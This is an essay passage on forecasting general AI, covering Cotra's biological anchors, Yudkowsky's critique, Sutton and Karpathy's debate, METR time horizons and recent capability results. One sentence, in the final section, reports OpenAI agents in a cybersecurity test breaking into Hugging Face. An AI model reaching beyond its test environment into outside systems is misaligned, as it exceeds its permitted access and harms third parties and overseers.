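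Shulman and Bostrom use estimates on which the Earth will support life for about 5.5 billion years, and people appeared 80 per cent of the way through, with about 1.1 billion years left. If evolving intelligence took one hard step, 80 per cent of successful planets would finish at least that early. If it took seven, 21 per cent would, and if it took 100, only about one in five billion would, so human evolution very probably did not depend on hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step probably happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

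The method limits the number of hard steps but gives almost no information about how hard each one was. Hanson imagined people who must each pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, and supposed that we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock would take a million years to pick on average, the successful people would have opened it in roughly a quarter of an hour, much like the other difficult locks. A single step that hard would make premise 2 false.

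Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect does not severely weaken either argument. The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports premise 2, and the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. Their conclusion seems fair, though the moderate support applies mostly to the evolution of animal brains and much less to the step that made people unusual.

### Cotra's anchors

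In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra tried several biological quantities as starting points, or "anchors". The resulting figures are totals in FLOP, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's are rates in FLOPS that a computer must sustain for a year.

The lifetime anchor assumes that training a machine is like raising a child. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 to get 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because AI programs need far more examples than people do and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge. Companies could already afford the lower part of the range around this estimate and had not produced transformative AI, so Cotra reduced the probability of low values, which raised the median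 to about 10²⁸.

The genome anchor starts from the idea that evolution searched through short genomes that build brains, and not through all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information. Suppose a model has that many adjustable numbers, runs at 10¹⁶ FLOPS and needs one example for each number. Because evolution selected for abilities that pay off over a lifetime, suppose each example lasts about five years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. The total is

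10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ FLOP.

Cotra's fuller calculation gave a median of about 3 × 10³³. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, because networks in 2020 used far more adjustable numbers for the same amount of computation.

The evolution anchor covers all the computing that animals' brains have done since the first neurons. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals and 10⁴ FLOPS per animal to get 10⁴¹ FLOP. The corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 10³⁴ FLOPS for a year, comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on using their neuron model that needs the least computing. With their model of a very simple single neuron, the total would be 1,000 times higher.

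Both calculations count only the computation done by brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the animals lived in a complex environment, which a computer would also have to simulate, and that this could add many orders of magnitude to the computation required. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this problem. Evolution took place in a physically realistic world, and simulating every particle of one would be infeasible. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would learn no faster than animals do, so important stages might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but nobody has built an environment known to be sufficient.

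Cotra gave 65 per cent of the probability to three further estimates, which assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The median is about 10³¹ FLOP if seconds or minutes are enough, 3 × 10³⁴ if it takes hours or days, and 10³⁸ if it takes months or years. Cotra gave 5 per cent to the lifetime anchor, 10 per cent each to the genome and evolution anchors, and the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

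Cotra had a good reason to think that engineers could search more efficiently than evolution. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10²³ FLOP. By Cotra's estimate, the animals of the past did more computing than that every second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. This is evidence that engineers can search more efficiently for a single demanding skill, but not yet that they can do so for general intelligence.

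### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written mostly as imaginary conversations, that all such estimates are useless for predicting what engineers will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thought they would use computation just as differently, and that people take comparing their computation seriously only because they don't know how either kind of mind works.

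In a 1988 book, Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky notes that they did so in 2008, so his forecast of computing power was accurate, but general AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky also thought that the evolution figure was predictably too high. Rerunning evolution appeals to people because it requires almost no understanding of how to design a mind. Understanding tends to accumulate, so builders will probably find a method that needs less computation. On this view, it is a mistake to treat 10⁴¹ or 10⁴³ FLOP as equally likely to be too high or too low.

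Defenders of the anchors reply that the evolution figure is better read as a rough upper limit. They argue that someone with no idea when general AI will arrive should expect it sooner on learning that people will soon be able to repeat evolution's computing cheaply. They also reject the comparison with 20 watts, because AI systems have improved fairly steadily as their makers used more computation, while intelligence has no similar relationship with electricity once computation is held fixed.

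Yudkowsky replied that a calculation sets an upper limit only if the method would work at all. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. AI systems have since gone far beyond that level, but this was not an exact test because their makers also changed the training methods. His point still matters for the evolution anchor. Evolution has worked at least once, but the computation it used is an upper limit for engineers only if evolution was not extraordinarily lucky and an environment that takes little computation to simulate would be enough. If both conditions hold, the figure is useful as a limit, but Yudkowsky is still right that it is a poor guide to how much computation engineers will actually need.

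### The anchors and real training runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustment | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10²⁸ | 20 times |
| Neural network, seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20,000 times |
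| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million times |
| Neural network, hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million times |
| Neural network, months or years | 10³⁸ | 200 billion times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |

Epoch AI also found that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run would match the evolution anchor about 20 years after Grok 4. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for so long, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Individual runs could therefore keep growing fivefold a year only by taking an ever larger share of the world's chips. At 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take about 36 years.

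The most capable models do not always use the most computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. This is a modest example of Yudkowsky's point that builders change how they use computation.

Better algorithms also make the raw comparison misleading, since Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports an estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate they would be 243 times as efficient after five years, and Grok 4's training would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 12 times the adjusted lifetime anchor but still almost a trillion times less than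 the evolution anchor.

Cotra's forecast, which put transformative AI around the 2050s, now looks too slow, mainly because it underestimated the growth of effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. This error had nothing to do with biology. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of an updated model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. The forecasters had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the later figure was 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective computation by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

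Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected an improvement of about 30 per cent a year, and the later estimate was 200 per cent. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system, an old task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent the least time on this part. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

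The anchors had surprisingly little effect on the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that learns over hours or days barely changes the result. The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but even an error of that size would hardly affect its conclusions about dates.

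Astral Codex Ten gives Yudkowsky partial credit. No wholly new approach had replaced deep learning by 2026, and progress had been smoother and more measurable than he expected. But he had also argued that general AI would probably come before 2050, because researchers would find a better method if deep learning turned out to be slow. That forecast now looks sound, although it was deep learning that sped up.

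## Whether today's AI systems are a shortcut

Deep learning succeeded because of faster computers and better algorithms, but also because researchers stopped trying to solve some problems that they had failed to solve for decades. In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini (2019) describes three decisions that made AI much cheaper to build, and argues that many of its social problems are delayed consequences of those decisions.

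### Three shortcuts and their later costs

The first decision was to use correlations instead of theories. Early AI researchers wanted to build machines based on the principles behind vision or language, much as space engineers work from the laws of physics. From the late 1990s, more and more researchers settled for statistical patterns. A spam filter can work without a theory of fraud if some words appear far more often in unwanted messages than in welcome ones. Researchers therefore no longer had to understand each subject, which they had attempted for decades without producing a usable translator. Later, this approach made it hard to tell people why a system had turned them down, even where the law entitles them to a reason, because each decision depends on an algorithm and more data than anyone can read through.

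Learning from correlations requires a great many examples, and paying people to produce them might have cost as much as developing the theories. Researchers therefore used data found "in the wild", in records that already existed for other purposes. Translators, for example, had already produced vast numbers of matching texts in two languages, whereas labelling parts of speech requires trained people, who often disagree. But found data reflects its writers' assumptions, so a program that learns the meanings of "nurse" and "pilot" from everyday text can also learn which sex people expect to do each job. The method also gave companies a reason to collect as much personal information as they could.

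The third shortcut was to treat users' behaviour as feedback. The designers of a 1996 document search system recorded which results people opened instead of asking them which were good. That saved users a chore, but a click is only a rough sign of satisfaction. Suppose a website shows each of two videos to 1,000 people. A hundred people click on the first and 90 are glad they did, while 150 click on the second and only 50 are glad. A system that learns from clicks will promote the second video. *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023) gives the example of 14-year-old Molly Russell. In 2022 a coroner partly blamed her death on an algorithm that had shown her harmful material she had not asked for.

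Cristianini calls the accumulated cost of putting such things right an "ethical debt". He doesn't think researchers should have refused it, since without the first shortcut they would still be struggling to write rules for telling a cat from a dog. He suggests repaying some of it by requiring explainable models for certain decisions, certifying where training data comes from, and allowing some services to use only feedback that users give deliberately. He expects these measures to cost money and make the systems less accurate.

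The shortcuts explain the opacity better than they explain the bias, because people who write rules by hand can build their own prejudices into those rules. Cristianini's history supports a fairly modest version of the claim about mechanism. He defines intelligence as doing the right thing in unfamiliar situations, and counts a program that recommends a new book as intelligent. Such a program doesn't think as people do, but it is a long way from general intelligence.

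### How a language model learns

Today's chatbots descend from the statistical language models that Jelinek's group built at IBM, as Cristianini points out. Such models calculate the probability of a string of words one word at a time:

P(*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, …) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next word given the words before it. Jelinek's group used only the previous two words. A modern language model estimates the same probabilities with a neural network and can use many thousands of previous words.

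In the first stage, called pretraining, the network is given a huge collection of text and predicts each token from those before it. Its error on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the network gave "France" a probability of 0.2, its error is 1.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's numbers, and if the probability rises to 0.5, the error falls to 0.69. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Learning grammar reduces the error a little, learning geography reduces it further, and learning arithmetic helps the network predict the last line of a worked sum.

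A pretrained network continues text, which doesn't by itself make it useful, so companies train it further on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to an algebra problem and a checking program finds that two are right. The right ones score 1 and the wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, each solution's reward is its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for the right ones and −0.25 for the others. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Checking programs can also test software or verify mathematical proofs.

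If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing, like a genetic algorithm whose fitness function gives no partial credit. Pretraining avoids this problem by making correct answers much more likely. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of writing a particular ten-token answer. A pretrained model that is right 1 per cent of the time would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer to learn from in 100 attempts.

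### What the models inherit

A language model might get the benefit of evolution's search without repeating it, because people with evolved brains wrote its training text. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, makes this argument in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), where he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It can't have learned to do that by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have given its brain a powerful starting state. AI developers won't rerun evolution, but they can use huge numbers of documents to give a network a starting state. The grandmasters' games played the same role on a small scale for David and colleagues' chess program.

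The comparison is apt but blurs a difference between what people and language models inherit. The human genome holds 750 million bytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is one bit for every 17,000 connections, so the genome cannot specify them individually. Evolution must have supplied instincts and a plan for growing a brain that learns, with most of a person's knowledge coming from experience. A language model's inheritance is nearly the reverse, since it gets its knowledge from text and people write its learning algorithm.

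Much of that knowledge also comes from a later search by human cultures. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. No one could work out alone how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely. People discovered the steps over many generations, and each generation learned them by copying its elders. A model trained on written accounts of such skills gets the results of that search without repeating it.

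Systems that learn from checkable answers show when this inheritance is necessary. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) compares several of DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, first studied 30 million moves from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero studied none and became stronger, so Go doesn't require human examples. But *StarCraft II* had too many possibilities for AlphaStar to start by playing itself, so its developers had to train it on human games first. Most real tasks are more open-ended than *StarCraft* and rarely come with a score. Karpathy doesn't find AlphaGo Zero's kind of success an impressive precedent, because he thinks Go is essentially a harder version of noughts and crosses.

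Reinforcement learning lets a language model go beyond the human text it learned from, since a checker can reward a correct answer that nobody has ever written down. But the model still starts from that text, and nobody seems to have produced a comparably broad system from checkable answers alone. For now, the argument that these models inherit other searchers' work is a good account of how they get started, but it doesn't establish a limit on what they can achieve.

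### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start. He told Patel that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An intelligent agent tries something, sees the result and adjusts. A language model makes no predictions about the world that could turn out false, and its only goal is to guess the next token, so for Sutton there is no fact about which answer is right. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

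Sutton's alternative starts with a goal and a running estimate of how well things are going. If a chess player takes a piece and its estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the increase of 0.15 serves as an immediate reward for the move, before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same method, called temporal-difference learning, could guide someone through ten years of building a company, because each sign of progress raises the estimate. Karpathy isn't convinced that it works for such distant rewards and suspects that people do something else.

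Patel objected that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, which is a kind of planning, whereas people have to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. The distinction is real, but it grants much of Patel's point. Sutton's complaint about missing goals fits pretraining much better than it fits reinforcement learning in which a checker marks the model's answers, since this gives the model a goal and a test of whether it has met that goal.

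He also argued that gradient descent does nothing to make a network generalise well. Suppose a network has seen that 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 6. It could learn to double the number, or it could learn the formula

2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3),

which gives the same three answers but turns 4 into 14 instead of 8. Both have zero error on the examples. Sutton thinks that when networks do pick the better rule, it is because researchers have tinkered until they found a design that does. Patel pointed to coding models, which increasingly choose designs that programmers like when many would work. Even if Sutton is right about the cause, such models still generalise. His point matters more for the claim about search, because the researchers' tinkering would then be part of the search, and the computation in a final training run would understate the total.

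The two men also disagreed about which animal to study. Patel wanted to know what lets people make semiconductors when no other animal can. Sutton answered that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language adds only a little.

In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton was slightly kinder to language models. He called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous computation but will run short of human text. He estimated that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint was that their "weights never change" once people start using them. Javed, who founded a company called Oak Lab with him, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Engineers could train it on artificial data only after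 experts had worked out what the data should look like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them.

Karpathy wrote *Animals vs Ghosts* in October 2025 in response to the first interview. He accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that people write the text that models learn from, select the examples of good answers and tune the problems used for reinforcement learning, and that nobody has an algorithm that can learn everything from experience in the world. But he doubted that squirrels show such an algorithm is possible, since a squirrel starts with everything evolution has built into its brain. He described AI developers as summoning ghosts instead of building animals, where a ghost is an imperfect replica of humanity distilled from its documents.

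The essay compares ghosts and animals with planes and birds in a single line near the end. Karpathy thought that further training might make the ghosts more like animals. He thought it equally worth considering that they would always be different and still change the world, in which case ghosts might be to animals as planes are to birds. He did not argue for this possibility. The comparison is also loose, because the Wrights took a few ideas from birds and measured the rest themselves, while a language model learns from trillions of samples of the ability it is meant to reproduce.

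### How models differ from brains

Models and brains learn by different rules. Sublime explains that training compares a network's output with the desired one and passes the difference back through the layers, so that each connection gets its own correction. Neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent. Sutton and Karpathy agree that animals hardly ever receive the correct action as a target. The nearest case Karpathy could think of was a parent guiding a child's hand to move a spoon. Animals also learn throughout their lives. A language model in use can take in new information only as text, in the conversation or in stored notes. Karpathy counts this as a form of learning, but Sutton does not. Training the network on something new can wipe out older skills, though Sutton thinks this can be fixed.

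The difference in data is easier to measure. Kodner and colleagues put the upper figure for a child at ten million words a year. Patel describes models trained on trillions of tokens, each averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

| Learner | Words | Years to hear them at a child's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20 | 200 million | 20 |
| GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | 225 billion | 22,500 |
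| A model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 7.5 trillion | 750,000 |

The last model was trained on 37,500 times as many words as the person has heard. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because a child also sees, touches and moves, and the model is expected to know law, chemistry and dozens of languages. But no child needs anywhere near this many words to learn to speak. Systems that learn from experience haven't needed less data so far. By Sublime's estimate, AlphaGo Zero's games against itself would have taken people nearly 45,000 years of non-stop play.

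Comparisons of energy depend heavily on what they include, as they did for the albatross and the Zephyr. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1,400 watts, including its share of the cooling. The training then took

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) × 1,400 ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁵ joules,

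or nearly 500 million kilowatt-hours, about 140,000 times as much as the brain. This is a rough figure, but changing the assumptions by a factor of two or three would not alter the picture. On the other hand, a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. With 140,000 copies, the training energy per copy is no more than a person's brain uses in growing up, before counting the electricity to run them. The brain's figure also leaves out all the energy that evolution spent. Oak Lab hopes to build a system with a trillion adjustable numbers that keeps learning on 20 watts, but that is a target and not a measurement.

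Activity inside artificial neural networks can be surprisingly similar to activity in brains. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then score how well the network's activity predicts that of the animal's neurons. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that such scores mean little until researchers know how well one animal's brain predicts another's. For example, if a network scores 0.54 after a correction for noisy measurements and a second animal's brain scores only 0.60, the network has reached 90 per cent of the score anyone could reasonably expect, even though 0.54 is well short of a perfect 1.

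By this standard, networks reach about 90 per cent on common tests of object recognition in macaques, and nearly as much in the visual cortex of mice. They fall far short in a frontal region of the primate brain, and there is also a clear gap in human hearing. Most of this work concerns networks that process images or sounds, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the high scores. Many published studies compare a network with repeated measurements of the same animal, which sets a higher ceiling and makes the network look worse. Some critics argue that networks predict the brain's activity largely by responding to the backgrounds of pictures. Feather and colleagues reply that the brain region in question responds to backgrounds too. Some researchers believe that all large networks are converging on one ideal representation of the world,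 which would make their likeness to the brain unsurprising. Feather and colleagues doubt this, because the best way to represent something depends on the hardware, and neurons work under very different constraints from chips.

Their own proposed test also has a weakness. A model passes if a statistical test can't distinguish model-to-brain differences from brain-to-brain differences, and if the model-to-brain differences are not systematically larger. With three animals, there may be only three comparisons of each kind. A standard two-sided rank test on so few numbers can never reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, so every model would meet the first condition and only the second could rule a model out.

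The vision networks learn by a rule that brains may not use, yet they develop internal patterns partly similar to those in brains, much as airliners and gulls both have curved wings. This complicates the claim about mechanism, because a machine can learn differently from a brain and still learn similar things.

### How general the systems of late 2026 are

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its testers record how long skilled people take to do each task, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing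 about tenfold a year.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these results depend on METR's estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

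A long time horizon is not the same as generality, because most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. METR also tried some tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly found in its own data that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and may not have sped up elsewhere.

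Ordinary research work falls somewhere in between. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Results varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the heaviest users at the company used $23,000 worth of AI in a day.

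Agents at a leading company fail at half of its three-hour tasks, while public models succeed at half of METR's 27-hour tasks. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two organisations chose their tasks and judged success differently, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A test has to state the problem fully, while a colleague's request usually depends on unwritten knowledge that everyone in the office shares. This fits Sutton's point about learning on the job.

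Karpathy's forecasts show how quickly expectations have changed. In October 2025, he thought it would take about a decade to fix the faults that kept AI agents from working like employees (quoted in Willison, 2025). By February 2026, he was writing that coding agents had "basically" worked since December (Willison, 2026). He had not withdrawn his other criticisms, including that agents couldn't remember what someone had told them.

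Mathematics provides the clearest case of a model going beyond its training text. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The model can't have been repeating an existing proof, because there wasn't one. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann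 Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI has also published new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These results fit Sutton's distinction, since mathematics needs no experience of the physical world, but they make it hard to go on describing such systems as mimics.

Unfamiliar puzzles test whether a system can cope without relevant training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing it. The same network was better at learning a new game when it could remember what it had already tried. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supply memory from outside the network, but it also means that a single score may depend on the set-up as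 much as on the model.

The evidence on physical skill is less favourable. In 2024, Burden and colleagues found that animals were still well ahead of legged robots. Self-driving cars are a partial success, and one of Sutton's interviewers at Sequoia Capital understood that newer companies train them mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to build each simulation, find where it differs from real roads and correct it. If every new physical job needs that much preparation, the builders can make many specialists this way, but the critic who complained that aircraft were not general fliers could make a similar complaint about robots.

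### Earlier arguments that deep learning could not become general

Sublime's paper gives several reasons for thinking neural networks a poor basis for general intelligence, and it is recent enough to be a fair test of such arguments. First, a network's inputs and outputs have fixed formats, so he thought it "absolutely impossible" for one to connect to systems that its makers had not intended it to use. This overlooked how much a system can do through text. A model that writes commands can operate any program that accepts them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

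Sublime also argued that gradient descent needs an objective with a calculable slope, which is hard to define when nobody knows the best answer. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem. In the algebra example, the checker's score of 1 or 0 has no slope, but the training method needs only the slope of the probability that the model gave to each solution, which can always be calculated. Somebody must still be able to recognise a good answer, though, and METR's results on judgement suggest that this part of the objection still holds.

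His most general argument was about diminishing returns. He defined *L*, a measure of how far a trained system can go beyond its examples, and reasoned that for any fixed design *L* must shrink towards zero as the examples increase, so repeated rounds of training would stop helping. That may be true, but it leaves open how capable the system will be by then. If the examples covered nearly every problem, *L* would be close to zero because almost nothing would be left to generalise to. Developers also don't keep the design fixed, and METR's trend shows no sign so far of levelling off.

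Sublime's requirement that a general intelligence remember the problems it had met, so that it would not repeat its mistakes, has held up better. Developers now give models notes, stored histories and very long conversations, and these help, as the ARC-AGI-3 result shows. But a model whose weights stay fixed still depends on these records, whereas a person who has practised a skill for a month no longer needs to consult notes about it.
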